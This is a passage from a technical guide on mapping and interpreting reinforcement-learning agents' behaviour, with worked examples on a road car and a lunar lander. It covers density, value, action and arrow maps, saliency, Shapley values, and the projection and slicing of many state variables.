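Liu and colleagues' own algorithm came closest to the original players on both measures, with a total reward 0.27 points from theirs and a divergence of 3.1. A simpler version, which treats the players' choices as independent, came within 1.8 points on reward, while random players were 28.3 points away. But the simpler version's divergence was 46.6, about a quarter of the random players' 191.3. They conclude that policies can earn similar rewards through very different play.

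The ranking of the divergences is more trustworthy than their sizes. A divergence as large as 46.6 arises when one map has almost no density where the other has plenty, and the estimate there depends heavily on the smoothing. The divergences also come from a single random seed. The maps show only where players went, not how fast they moved or whether the two players were close together at the same moment.

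A heat map of visits may establish little by itself. In *Learning to Lead Themselves* (Kamthan, 2025), three simulated drones had to spread out over three landmarks without communicating. The heat map adds up the visits of all three over 100 episodes, so it doesn't show which drone went where. It shows broad coverage with frequent visits to central areas, which Kamthan reads as evidence of "partial task specialization" without a complete division of the space.

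The heat map can't support even that claim, because it pools the drones and would look the same whether each drone always went to its own landmark or they swapped landmarks every episode. The success rate is better evidence. A different drone covered each landmark in 91% of episodes, which shows that the drones spread out within an episode. To show that each drone specializes, Kamthan would need a separate map for each one, with the landmarks in the same places throughout.

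### Visits expected after an action

A density map covers all the recorded behaviour at once. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proposed a map for a single decision, which they call a belief map. It gives the expected number of discounted future visits to each state, and to each action taken there, after the agent takes a particular action now.

A corridor has three cells, A, B and C, followed by a goal. Each step from a cell gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a further 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent is in B, and its policy is to move right. If it moves right, it visits B, C and the goal, with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If it moves left once and then follows its policy, it visits B, A, B, C and the goal.

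| | A | B | C | Goal | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per visit | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 | |
| Discounted visits after moving right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 6.20 |
| Discounted visits after moving left | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 3.12 |

Multiplying each number of visits by its reward and adding up the row gives the action's value, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. This works because a return is a sum of discounted rewards, and adding them step by step or place by place gives the same total. The reward must depend only on the state and action. Here, the map also shows that the values differ because moving left adds two visits to the cells and delays reaching the goal.

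A state's value doesn't show which route the agent's estimate is based on. In an example from Yau and colleagues, an agent chooses between two routes that both lead to a reward of 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 either way. They therefore build the map during training. Whenever the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, the algorithm makes a matching update to the map, moving it towards one visit to the current state plus the discounted visits that follow. If the map and the value estimates both start at zero, the visits multiplied by their rewards add up to the estimated values after every update. Neural networks start from random numbers, so this guarantee doesn't hold for them, although the method still gave recognizable maps in tests.

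An analyst with only the finished agent can take the action in a simulator, let the agent continue, and count what happens over many runs. The counts give a map of what the agent does next. Yau and colleagues' map instead shows the future that the agent's value estimates are based on, which can differ from what the agent does. In blackjack, they trained an agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its map gave too much weight to going bust after taking a card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing cards too early.

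The maps grow quickly with the size of the problem. For a pole-balancing task with 162 states and two actions, a table of action values has 324 entries, one for each state-action pair. A full set of maps has 324 entries for each pair, or about 105,000 in total. Yau and colleagues accept that the method suits problems with few variables.

### Three sources of value

A value map can use recorded returns, the critic's predictions, or the average return over fresh runs that begin in chosen states.

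| Source | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded returns | A log | Luck, and episodes cut short |
| Critic's predictions | Access to the agent's critic | Errors from training |
| Fresh runs | A simulator that can start in any state | Cost |

A *recorded return* shows how one run turned out, which may be far from the expected outcome. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models learning to solve mathematics problems. An answer earned 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Every step of a correct answer therefore had a recorded return of 1, even a step from which most continuations would have failed. To measure the actual values, the researchers paused 64 answers at 19 points each and generated 128 to 256 new endings from each point. The success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next.

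The *critic's* predictions missed many of those changes, staying comparatively flat and sometimes moving in the wrong direction. The researchers found the same problem in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a frozen maze without falling into holes. As they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's value map became smoother and less accurate.

Li and colleagues trace part of this to the critic's training. When every step of an episode has the same target R, the average squared error splits into two parts:

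average of (prediction − R)² = (average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions

If R is 1, predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 have an average squared error of 0.13, while two predictions of 0.7 have an error of only 0.09, so flat predictions give a lower error within one episode. Over enough episodes, the correct values would give the lowest total error, but a critic learning from limited data may not learn them. When the researchers trained the critic on only three or four well-separated points in each answer, its error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points they compared.

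A map drawn from a critic may blur sharp borders, such as the edges of holes in the ice or of the zone from which a car can still stop.

A critic can also look well trained and still be wrong. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that critics for a simulated two-legged walker matched their training targets closely but were off by about 50% from the returns. The targets are partly built from the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can match them without being accurate. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) compared a critic with direct simulation in a ventilation-control task. The critic had been useful in training, but it picked the best of the candidate actions in only 5 of 10 states.

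Fresh runs are the best check, provided that they use the same policy and environment. Their error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) gives a bound for returns between 0 and 1: with 95% probability, the average of 100 independent runs is within 0.14 of the true value. Halving that margin takes 400 runs. Checking a whole map takes many more. To check a critic at just 256 state-action pairs, *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 runs for each pair, more than half a million in all.

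Some agents are too slow for this. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a small language model needed three to six seconds for each step, so it used a policy that moves at random instead, which could finish over 1,000 games of the puzzle *2048* in under three seconds. Random play may be good enough for training, but a value map made from it would show how well a random player does from each state. A state that is dangerous for a random player may be easy for the agent.

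### When the sources disagree

If the recorded returns in a region differ from those of fresh runs, the analyst should first check how many episodes went into the recorded average and whether time limits cut any of them short. The fresh runs may also start from different states within the region or use a different version of the agent. If none of these explains the gap, the recording setup probably differs from the simulator in some way.

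A critic's predictions may differ from the returns of fresh runs because the critic is wrong or because it predicts a different quantity. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm behind Bewley and Lawry's lander agent, trains its critic to predict the reward plus a bonus for randomness in the actions, so even a perfect critic would not match the returns. If both measure the same quantity, the difference is worth mapping. Where the critic predicts far too high a return, that error may explain why the policy learned to go there.

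Comparing the critic with single recorded returns is less useful. If half the runs from a state return 0 and half return 100, a perfect critic predicts 50 and is wrong by 50 every time. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) notes that some early work tested value estimates this way. It describes a more standard method, which is to average the returns of many runs from each state in a fixed set, store the averages and use them for every comparison.

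The critic's values can also match the recorded returns when both are wrong. This may happen if the agent's training and the analyst's log both treat a time limit as a real ending.

### Episodes cut short

As with the car that swings back and forth indefinitely, a time limit lowers the recorded returns. With a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.99, every state is worth 100, but with n steps left the recorded return is only

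100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This gives about 63 when 100 steps remain and about 10 when 10 remain. The average over a region that the agent visits evenly throughout 100-step episodes would be about 37.

The error can also create a pattern where none exists. If every episode starts on the left and the agent slowly drifts to the right, the records on the left have many steps remaining and those on the right have few. The map would show value falling from about 63 to about 10 across the road, although every state is worth 100. With a reward of −1 per step, the false slope would run the other way. A crash just after the cut-off would not appear on the map. A simple test is to colour the same regions by the average number of steps remaining. If that map resembles the value map, the time limit may have caused the pattern.

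A time limit is sometimes a real end to the task rather than an error. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a widely used software standard for environments, gives the example of a racing car that would crash just after the finish line. If the race ends at the line, the crash should not count because it never happens, but it should count if only the recording stops there.

The same choice affects the critic during training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained agents on a grid with two goals, one more rewarding than the other. With unlimited time, the best policy is always to go to the more rewarding goal. The agent failed to learn this policy when training treated the time limit as an ending, but learned it when training added the estimated future value at the cut-off.

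### Regions with few visits

The estimated value of a rarely visited region is an average over only a few episodes, and it is especially unreliable when disasters are rare. If an agent crashes in 5% of runs from a region and loses 100 points each time, crashes lower the region's true value by 5 points. With only 10 recorded episodes, there is about a 60% chance that none includes a crash, in which case the region looks safe. If exactly one does, the map shows a loss of 10 points, twice the true figure.

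The few episodes may also be unusual. An agent that seldom leaves its normal route may do so only after something has gone wrong, such as a bad start. Low returns in the region may then reflect that earlier problem, through a variable the map doesn't show, rather than the region itself. The critic's estimates can't replace these returns, because the critic was also trained on little data from these states.

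The variation in the returns is a poor warning of too few episodes, because three episodes that happened to end alike show no variation. It is better to print the number of episodes beside the value map, or to fade regions with few episodes, and to run new simulations from any of those regions that matter.

### What value showed on the road

Bewley and Lawry give each of their four road maps its own colour scale. The brightest colour stands for about 3.6 on one map and about 0 on another, so a reader cannot compare brightness across policies.

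When each wall gives a reward of 10 and speed carries a small penalty, value runs from about 4 to 10 and is highest just before a wall. Values are lower in the middle because the car takes longer to reach a wall from there, not because the agent drives badly. A car at rest in the centre needs about 55 steps at full acceleration to reach either wall. Discounting reduces the reward of 10 to about 5.8 over that time, and the speed penalty subtracts about 1 more.

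When the penalty for hitting a wall is 100, value is high inside a central zone and low outside it. The stopping distance, about 500 × speed² units of road, determines the border of that zone. A car moving right at a speed of 0.05 can still stop in time from position 1.7 but not from 1.8. Above a speed of about 0.077, the car can't stop in time even with the whole road ahead of it. Value is low beyond the border because no policy could stop the car in time, not because the learned policy drives badly there.

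The cut-off error affects any car still driving after 100 steps, but it hardly shows on this map because the missing speed rewards amount to only a few points on a scale from −100 to about 0. The maps for the two policies that face no wall penalty have scales covering less than four points, so an error of the same size could completely change a region's colour there.

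## Making and reading maps of actions and derivatives

The value maps of the road show where a car can no longer avoid a wall. To show what its driver does there, the analyst colours the same regions by action and draws arrows for the resulting movement.

### Action maps

For an agent with a few separate actions, each region usually takes the colour of its most common action. For continuous actions, such as a throttle setting, Bewley and Lawry use the mean.

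A map coloured by the most common action in each region doesn't show how common that action is. A region where the car accelerates in 51% of the records gets the same colour as one where it always accelerates. Fading the colour as the share falls solves this. Mapping the mean action can be worse, because the agent may never take that action. If an agent avoids a tree by steering fully left (−1) half the time and fully right (+1) the other half, its mean action is 0, which would take it straight into the tree.

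The analyst can colour each grid cell by the action the policy outputs for the state at the cell's centre, instead of averaging recorded actions. This fills in regions the agent never visited, though its behaviour there may never matter. Testing only one point per cell can also miss a narrow band of states where the policy acts differently.

A tree's cuts run parallel to the axes, so a curved border appears on the map as a staircase. The steps are an artifact of the tree, and adding leaves makes them smaller.

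### What the road agents do

One of Bewley and Lawry's road policies earns a reward of 1.5 for hitting the left wall, nothing for hitting the right wall, and a reward for speed. Its action map contains an island of states where the car accelerates towards the right wall. Bewley and Lawry explain that the car cannot avoid hitting that wall from these states, but it can still earn speed rewards by accelerating before it crashes.

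This choice barely affects the return. Suppose the car is at position 2.6 with a speed of 0.04, so that it needs about 0.8 units of road to stop but has only 0.4 left before the wall. It crashes after 10 steps with a return of about 0.42 if it accelerates all the way, and after 12 steps with a return of about 0.39 if it brakes all the way. The returns are close because each step's reward equals the distance the car covers in that step, and the distance to the wall is the same either way. On the last step before the wall, the choice makes no difference, so the colour there is arbitrary. An action map draws such borders as sharply as those where the choice of action determines whether the car crashes.

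The policy that loses 100 points at either wall has a Z-shaped border between its two actions, which makes the car oscillate around the middle of the road. In a simplified example with round numbers, position is on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical. The Z's top bar lies at a speed of 0.03 and its bottom bar at −0.03, and its diagonal runs from position 1.2 at the bottom to 1.8 at the top. The car pushes left above the Z and to the right of its diagonal, and pushes right below the Z and to the left of its diagonal.

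A car at rest at position 0.75 pushes right and reaches a speed of 0.03 at position 1.2. The actions in the top bar then keep it near that speed until position 1.8, where it starts to push left. It comes to rest at 2.25 and makes the same journey in reverse, staying at least 0.75 from both walls.

The slant of the diagonal keeps the car from settling at the centre. A slow car passes the centre before it begins to brake, so each swing is wider than the last until the bars limit its speed. If the diagonal slanted the other way, the car would brake before the centre and its swings would die out, which would be bad for an agent rewarded for speed.

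### Drawing the arrows

To make an arrow plot, the analyst averages the state derivative in each region and draws the result as an arrow from the region's centre. The arrow shows only the changes in the two variables on the axes.

The changes in position and speed need a common scale before they are drawn as an arrow. On the road, a typical step might change position by 0.05, which is 1.7% of its range, and speed by 0.001, which is 0.5% of its range. The arrow would look horizontal if drawn from the raw numbers, but it has a visible slope when each change is drawn as a fraction of its range. The scaled arrows are very short, so the analyst has to enlarge them all by the same factor. Scaling affects the arrows' angles, so angles can be compared only between maps that use the same scaling.

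Bewley and Lawry recommend arrow plots for finding changes of direction, cycles and regions of constancy. For the simplified Z, the arrows form a clockwise loop, pointing right along the top, down on the right, left along the bottom and up on the left.

At a turning point, such as position 2.25, the car's speed is zero and the arrow points straight down. The car is stationary for a moment but is about to move left. In a region where the car stays parked, the arrows shrink to zero length.

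### When arrows cancel

An arrow can also vanish because opposite movements cancel. The table gives the changes in one variable for four invented regions.

| Recorded changes | Average (the arrow) | Variance (the impurity) |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half +1, half −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three-quarters +1, one quarter −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first two regions have no arrows, although nothing moves in one and everything moves in the other. The last two have identical arrows, although a quarter of the records in one of them run the opposite way. Only the variance distinguishes the regions in each pair, so Bewley and Lawry place a map of derivative impurity beside the arrows to show where the arrows are reliable. If the state has more variables than the plot, it is better to calculate impurity from only the two on the axes. Otherwise, a region may look unreliable because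 of a variable that the arrows don't show.

High impurity can come from two-way traffic, from chance, or from a gradual turn within a large region. Splitting the region helps distinguish these causes, because smaller regions reduce impurity from a gradual turn but not from two-way traffic at the same spot. An even simpler check is to draw a few dozen individual arrows.

When an agent moves around a space, an analyst can map how predictable its heading is at each place. *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps* (Govoni and Romanczuk, 2024) does this for simulated agents that evolved to find a hidden patch in a square arena by looking at its walls. Some agents travelled in straight lines with a few sharp turns, while others looped around as they gradually approached the patch. The measure of predictability, called "directedness", was lower on average for the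 looping agents. For the straight-line agents, it dropped near the patch and near the curves where they turned, so low directedness marked the places where these agents made decisions.

Averaging can also be useful. The paths of the looping agents showed no clear pattern, but a field of arrows made from their actions showed an overall tendency to move towards the patch.

### Direction in foragers and Pokémon players

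Arrow maps are a natural way to look for turning preferences that nobody designed. Abmarl's *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, a page of documentation for simulation software, describes an agent that collects resources on a square map and can see only three squares away. When it sees no resources, it follows the edges of the map clockwise. The agent receives rewards for resources and small penalties for taking time and for trying to leave the map, none of which depend on whether it circles clockwise or anticlockwise.

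The page shows this clockwise preference in videos. An arrow map limited to steps with no resource in view would show it as a ring of arrows along the edges. Several foragers trained together also went clockwise, which is weak evidence of a common cause because two arbitrary preferences would agree half the time.

*Metrics and Visualization* describes another project, which trained agents to play the 1996 game *Pokémon Red*, 288 at a time. Peter Whidden, who had made a popular video about an earlier agent, set up a live map of their positions, and the team also used a heat map of visits. After the team misweighted the reward for cutting down trees, the heat map showed agents walking a loop that let them cut as many as possible. The heat map would have looked the same whichever way they walked. Arrows would show the direction if all the agents went the same way round, but would cancel out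 if half went each way.

### Separating the agent from the physics

On the road, the driver's action affects only the vertical part of each arrow, since the horizontal part follows from the car's current speed. Any car with a positive speed moves right, so the arrows in the top half of the map point right whatever the driver does.

With a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, the analyst can separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. The method is to run one step with the agent's action and another from the same state with a reference action, such as leaving the engine off:

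change in state = change with the engine off + difference made by the agent's action

Suppose a falling craft's vertical speed would change by −0.03 with the engine off and changes by −0.01 with the agent's throttle setting. The agent contributes +0.02. The ordinary arrow shows the total change, so it points down even though the agent is pushing up. Drawing separate arrows for the engine-off change and the agent's contribution makes the upward push visible.

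The mapmaker can choose the reference action. The road car can't switch its engine off, but the average of its two actions could serve as the reference because it leaves the speed unchanged. One step may be too short to measure an action's effect. An engine can change the speed immediately but the position only from the next step, so measuring its effect on position requires longer runs.

Without a simulator, the analyst can compare records in which the agent took different actions in the same region. This is less reliable, because the agent may have had a reason to act differently. For example, the cars that braked may have been the ones closest to the wall.

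### The slope of value

To judge how much an action matters, the analyst needs to know how quickly value changes around a state. The usual estimate is a *finite difference*, which compares the values at two nearby points:

slope of value in position = [V(position + h) − V(position − h)] / 2h

The table applies this to the road policy that loses 100 points at either wall. The values are rough calculations from the stopping distances, rounded to the nearest ten.

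| Speed | Position 1.5 | Position 1.7 | Position 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −70 | −70 | −80 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −70 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At position 1.7 and speed 0.05, the slope in position is (−70 − 0)/0.4, or −175 per unit of road. The slope in speed is (−70 − 0)/0.02, or −3,500 per unit of speed. It is steeper partly because speeds on this road are so small. To compare actions, the analyst multiplies the slope by the difference the actions make. Accelerating instead of braking makes the next speed 0.002 higher, which at this slope would mean about 7 fewer points.

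The true loss is much larger, at more than 60 points. If the car brakes, it reaches position 1.75 at a speed of 0.049 and can still stop in time, but if it accelerates, it gets there at 0.051 and can't. The estimate is too low because value drops sharply here and the finite difference spreads the drop over the whole gap between grid points.

Halving the gap between the points is a good test for a cliff. With points at 1.6 and 1.8, the estimated slope in position doubles to about −350, because the same drop now occurs over half the distance. On a smooth slope, the estimate would hardly change. For the bad driver from earlier, the estimate stays close to −16 per unit of road at either spacing.

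Small gaps magnify noise. If two average values each have a standard error of 5 and lie 0.4 units of road apart, the slope between them has a standard error of about 18, which is enough to hide the bad driver's slope completely.

A steep slope means that the action matters only if the agent can still move in the direction of the slope. In the top row of the table, value falls as the car gets closer to the wall, but no action can prevent the crash. In a flat region, one odd action does little harm if the agent then returns to its policy, but repeated odd actions could still do harm.

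An agent can strongly prefer one action over another even when their values barely differ. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents consistently chose Charmander as their first creature, although Squirtle is the most effective against Brock, an important early opponent. The paper attributes this to discounting, because reaching Squirtle takes one more action than reaching Charmander, which delays the reward for making a choice.

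The paper's discount factor of 0.997 supports this explanation. A delay of one step reduces the event reward of 2 by 0.006. Beating Brock also earns an event reward of 2, but it takes more than 3,000 steps, so that reward is worth only about 0.0002 at the time of the choice. Swapping the creatures' places would test the explanation directly.

### Sensitivity

The analyst can estimate sensitivity, which is the derivative of the action with respect to a state variable, by feeding the policy two slightly different values of that variable and keeping all the others fixed:

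sensitivity = [action(variable + h) − action(variable − h)] / 2h

For an agent with separate actions, the probability of one action can take the place of the action itself.

As an example, a cart should stay at position 0, and at every step its controller moves it by

- −0.8 × position when the cart is left of 0
- −0.4 × position when the cart is right of 0

The sensitivity is −0.8 on the left and −0.4 on the right. The controller always pushes the cart in the correct direction, so an action map with one colour for "push left" and another for "push right" would look perfectly balanced. The cart's movements are not balanced at all:

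| Step | Starting on the left | Starting on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.008 | 0.216 |

The distance from 0, summed over all steps, is 1.25 for the cart that starts on the left and 2.5 for the one that starts on the right. If random knocks push the cart equally often and equally hard in both directions, its average position will be to the right of 0. A density map could show this imbalance, but the sensitivities show its cause.

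At position 0, the formula takes one point from each side and gives −0.6, which is not the sensitivity on either side. Calculating the slope separately for each side gives the correct values, −0.8 on the left and −0.4 on the right. Averaging the sensitivity over the whole map would also hide the difference between the two sides.

### Saliency for agents that see images

When an agent's state is a screen image, it consists of thousands of pixels, and the derivative with respect to any one of them means little. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, note that maps of these derivatives are quick to compute but often hard to interpret. Changing the pixels in the direction of the derivative tends to produce an image that could never appear in the game.

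Their alternative is to blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the policy's output changes. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it, then

altered frame = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the altered frame is blurred near the chosen point and sharp elsewhere. For instance, blurring the ball in *Pong* makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen.

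The network gives each action a raw score, which a final step converts into probabilities. With u for the scores from the original frame and u′ for those from the altered frame, the *saliency* of the point is

saliency = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

The sum runs over the actions. If the scores for three actions change from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1.5 and 0, the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0.25), or 0.625. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives a map of the screen. For the critic, the saliency is half the squared change in predicted value.

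Greydanus and colleagues point out that the change in scores approximates a slope in the direction of the blur, which makes saliency a counterpart of sensitivity. Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show which action a patch makes more likely. Saliency can also be above zero when the policy hasn't changed, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If all three scores rise by 1, for example, the saliency is 1.5. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities.

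Their *Pong* agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, saliency was high around the agent's paddle and low almost everywhere else, even at the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. That is plausible, but the blur affects only the current frame and the agent has a memory. An agent that had followed the ball in earlier frames might also react little to a single blurred frame. Blurring the ball for several frames, or changing how the opponent plays, would help decide between the two explanations.

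### Contribution instead of slope

Shapley values measure how much knowing a variable contributed to the agent's choice, rather than the effect of a small change in it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, start with the probability of an action when none of the variables are known and reveal them one by one. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when it is revealed, taken over every possible order:

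φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [p(C and i) − p(C)]

Here n is the number of variables, C is a set of variables already known, |C| is its size, and p is the probability of the action given what is known. The sum runs over every set C that doesn't include variable i.

In one example, a car reaches a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance to its destination as "right, 10 miles". Agent A follows the sign's direction when that is visible and otherwise picks a side at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles", and otherwise picks at random. With the whole sign visible, both agents are certain to turn right.

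| Known to the agent | A turns right | B turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For agent A, learning the direction always raises the probability by 0.5, so direction gets a credit of 0.5 and distance gets none. For agent B, whichever fact comes first raises the probability by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

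Sensitivity gives a different result for agent B. The direction and the distance on the sign are each enough to make B turn right, so B still turns right if only one of them changes. Its sensitivity to each is zero, although the two together fully determine its choice. An analyst who changed one variable at a time would conclude that B ignores the sign.

Shapley values depend on how the analyst fills in the unknown variables. Beechey and colleagues mainly average over the states that the agent visits and that match the known variables. This can give credit to a variable that the policy never uses. For example, the bad driver ignores its position, but if it always starts slowly near the left wall, its position helps to predict whether it is still accelerating, and so gets some of the credit. Filling in the unknown variables without regard to the known ones gives position no credit, but it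 relies on combinations that never occur, such as a fast car right beside the left wall. The number of sets of known variables also doubles with each added variable, from 256 for eight variables to 65,536 for sixteen, so larger problems require sampling.

A variable can strongly influence an agent's action without affecting its return. In another version of the junction example, where the left and right routes are equally long, the sign determines which way the car turns but not how far it travels. Beechey and colleagues therefore calculate separate Shapley values for the agent's behaviour, for its actual returns and for predictions of those returns.

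## Reducing many variables to two, with a lunar lander as the example

The car on the road has only two state variables, so one page can show all its states. The lander has eight, listed in the simulator's documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*: the horizontal position x, the height y, the speeds in those two directions, the tilt, the tilt's rate of change (the *spin*), and two flags that record whether each leg is touching the ground. The landing pad is at x = 0, y = 0.

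For a map with two of these variables on its axes, Bewley and Lawry either average over the other six, which they call projection, or hold them fixed, which they call slicing.

### Projection

Projection starts from the finished tree, in which each leaf is a box with a range for every variable. The analyst chooses two axes, such as x and y, and lists every x and y value at which a leaf begins or ends. Lines at these values divide the page into rectangular tiles. No leaf border crosses the inside of a tile, so each leaf's projection covers a given tile either completely or not at all.

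Several leaves can cover the same tile, because they may differ in speed or tilt. To find them all, the analyst extends the tile through the full range of the other six variables and notes which leaves it passes through. The tile then takes the weighted average of their predictions, where

weight of a leaf = records in the leaf × (tile's range of x / leaf's range of x) × (tile's range of y / leaf's range of y)

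For example, suppose a tile runs from 0 to 0.2 in x and from 0.5 to 0.6 in y. Three leaves cover it, one each for slow, medium and fast descents. The numbers are invented.

| Leaf | Records | Range of x | Range of y | Share of x range in tile | Share of y range in tile | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow) | 600 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 100 |
| B (medium) | 200 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 |
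| C (fast) | 500 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 | −50 |

The tile's value is (60 × 100 + 100 × 40 − 40 × 50)/200, or 40. Leaf B has the fewest records but the largest weight, because half of its records should lie within the tile.

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly repeats the leaf's range on the first axis as its second denominator, which should be the range on the second axis. In the example, the printed formula would change the weights to 75, 100 and 10, and the tile's value to 59. Bewley and Lawry add that neither fraction can exceed 1, which is true only of the corrected formula, so their program probably used that one.

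Each weight is an estimate of how many of a leaf's records lie within the tile, assuming that the records are spread evenly through the leaf. If all 600 of leaf A's records were at heights above 0.6, none of them would belong in the tile, and the tile's value should be 14 instead of 40. An analyst who still has the log can avoid this assumption by averaging the records that fall within each tile. Some tiles will then be empty, but the log has no evidence for those tiles anyway.

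For discrete actions, the analyst adds up the weighted counts of each action and shows the action with the highest total. For arrows, the analyst averages each component separately. Density is weighted by each leaf's scaled volume instead of its number of records. If two leaves of equal volume cover a tile, with densities of 100 and 1, weighting by volume gives 50.5, their combined density. Weighting by records would give about 99, because the dense leaf's larger number of records would raise both its density and its weight.

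### What the average mixes together

Bewley and Lawry call the result a partial dependence plot, but that name usually belongs to a different calculation. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, separates the two:

partial dependence at x = average prediction over all the records, after setting every record's position to x

conditional average at x = average prediction over the records that are actually near x

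Statisticians often call a plot of the conditional average an M plot. Projection produces an M plot because it averages over the records within each tile.

The distinction matters when the other variables differ from place to place. In the next table, which is also invented, a slow descent has a value of 100 and a fast one has a value of 40 on either side of the pad.

| Side | Slow descents | Fast descents | Conditional average | Partial dependence |
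|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 800 | 200 | 88 | 79 |
| Right | 500 | 500 | 70 | 79 |

The conditional average is 18 points higher on the left, although position has no effect on value at any given speed. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives a similar example with house prices. If only the number of rooms affects the price of a house, a conditional average will still show the price rising with floor area, because larger houses usually have more rooms.

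Partial dependence removes this difference but creates impossible states. To calculate a value for y = 1, it would set the height to 1 in every record, including those with both legs on the ground. The tree still gives a prediction for such a state because its leaves cover the whole space, but no recorded flight contains one. Apley demonstrates the problem with 200 points scattered close to a diagonal line. At each value of the first variable, partial dependence averages over the full range of the second, although most of that range has no data near that value.

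Apley's solution is to average differences instead of predictions. The analyst cuts x into narrow bands and, for each record in a band, calculates how much the prediction changes from the band's left edge to its right edge, keeping the record's other variables fixed. Averaging these differences within each band and adding the averages from left to right gives a curve of *accumulated local effects*. In the table's example every difference is zero, so the curve is flat. The two-variable version shows only the effect of the combination beyond the variables' separate effects. If being on the left were an advantage whatever the value of the other variable, that would appear on the curve for x but not on the two-variable map.

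The conditional average is still correct. If the agent's policy brings the lander down faster on the right, the lower value there is a real consequence of that policy. But the map can't show whether the value is lower because of the position or the accompanying speed.

### Slicing

A slice does no averaging. The analyst fixes the other six variables, for example at no tilt, no spin, no horizontal speed, a moderate rate of descent and both legs off the ground. The leaves whose ranges include all six values appear on the page as rectangles, which can't overlap because each state belongs to only one leaf. (The printed rule for selecting these leaves has another slip. It compares each fixed value with the leaf's upper limit on the first axis instead of its upper limit for the variable in question.)

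Bewley and Lawry use slices mainly to show how small a change in the state would alter a prediction. Their method finds the point nearest to the current state in every leaf with a different prediction, such as a different action. It keeps the points that require changing the fewest variables and picks the closest of those. For example, a car on the road that is pushing right would push left if its speed were 0.045 or more. When only one or two variables have to change, a slice can show the current state and the alternative. It also shows whether the alternative lies in a large region or a small one, where a slight change in the state would change the prediction again.

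Slices can mislead because they can run through states the agent never enters. For example, a slice at a high rate of descent includes points just above the ground, where this agent would always have slowed down, and the leaf that covers those points may have got all its records from higher up. A matching slice of the density map shows this, but a plot of the recorded points near the slice is better.

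The fixed values can also create a left-right difference. If the slice holds horizontal speed at 0.2 towards the left, a lander on the right of the pad is approaching it and one on the left is drifting away, so even an agent that treats both sides alike will probably have higher value on the right. For a fair comparison, the analyst can set horizontal speed, tilt and spin to zero, or draw a second slice with their signs reversed and the two leg flags swapped. Partial dependence has the same weakness, since it combines the same set of horizontal speeds with both sides of the pad.

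### Between a projection and a slice

Projection and slicing are extreme cases of one method, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each of the other variables and averages only between them. The result is the projection when the limits are as wide as the data, and it approaches the slice as they narrow to single values. In the three-leaf example, the full average is 40, but limiting the rate of descent to the slow range leaves only leaf A and gives 100. If a limit cuts through a leaf, the leaf's weight is also multiplied by the fraction of its range that lies within the limits.

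Narrow limits on several variables exclude most of the data. If the records were evenly spread and the analyst kept only the middle fifth of the range for each of the two speeds, the tilt and the spin, 160 of 100,000 records would remain for the whole map. A real lander spends much of its time close to upright, so more would remain, but probably not enough to fill in the edges of the map.

A projection is still the natural first map, because it uses all the records and the analyst doesn't have to know where to look. But it can completely hide an asymmetry. If an agent does better from the left in slow descents and better from the right in fast ones, the two differences may cancel. Repeating the projection within two or three ranges of the most important remaining variable takes little extra work and can reveal such differences.

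### Embeddings such as t-SNE

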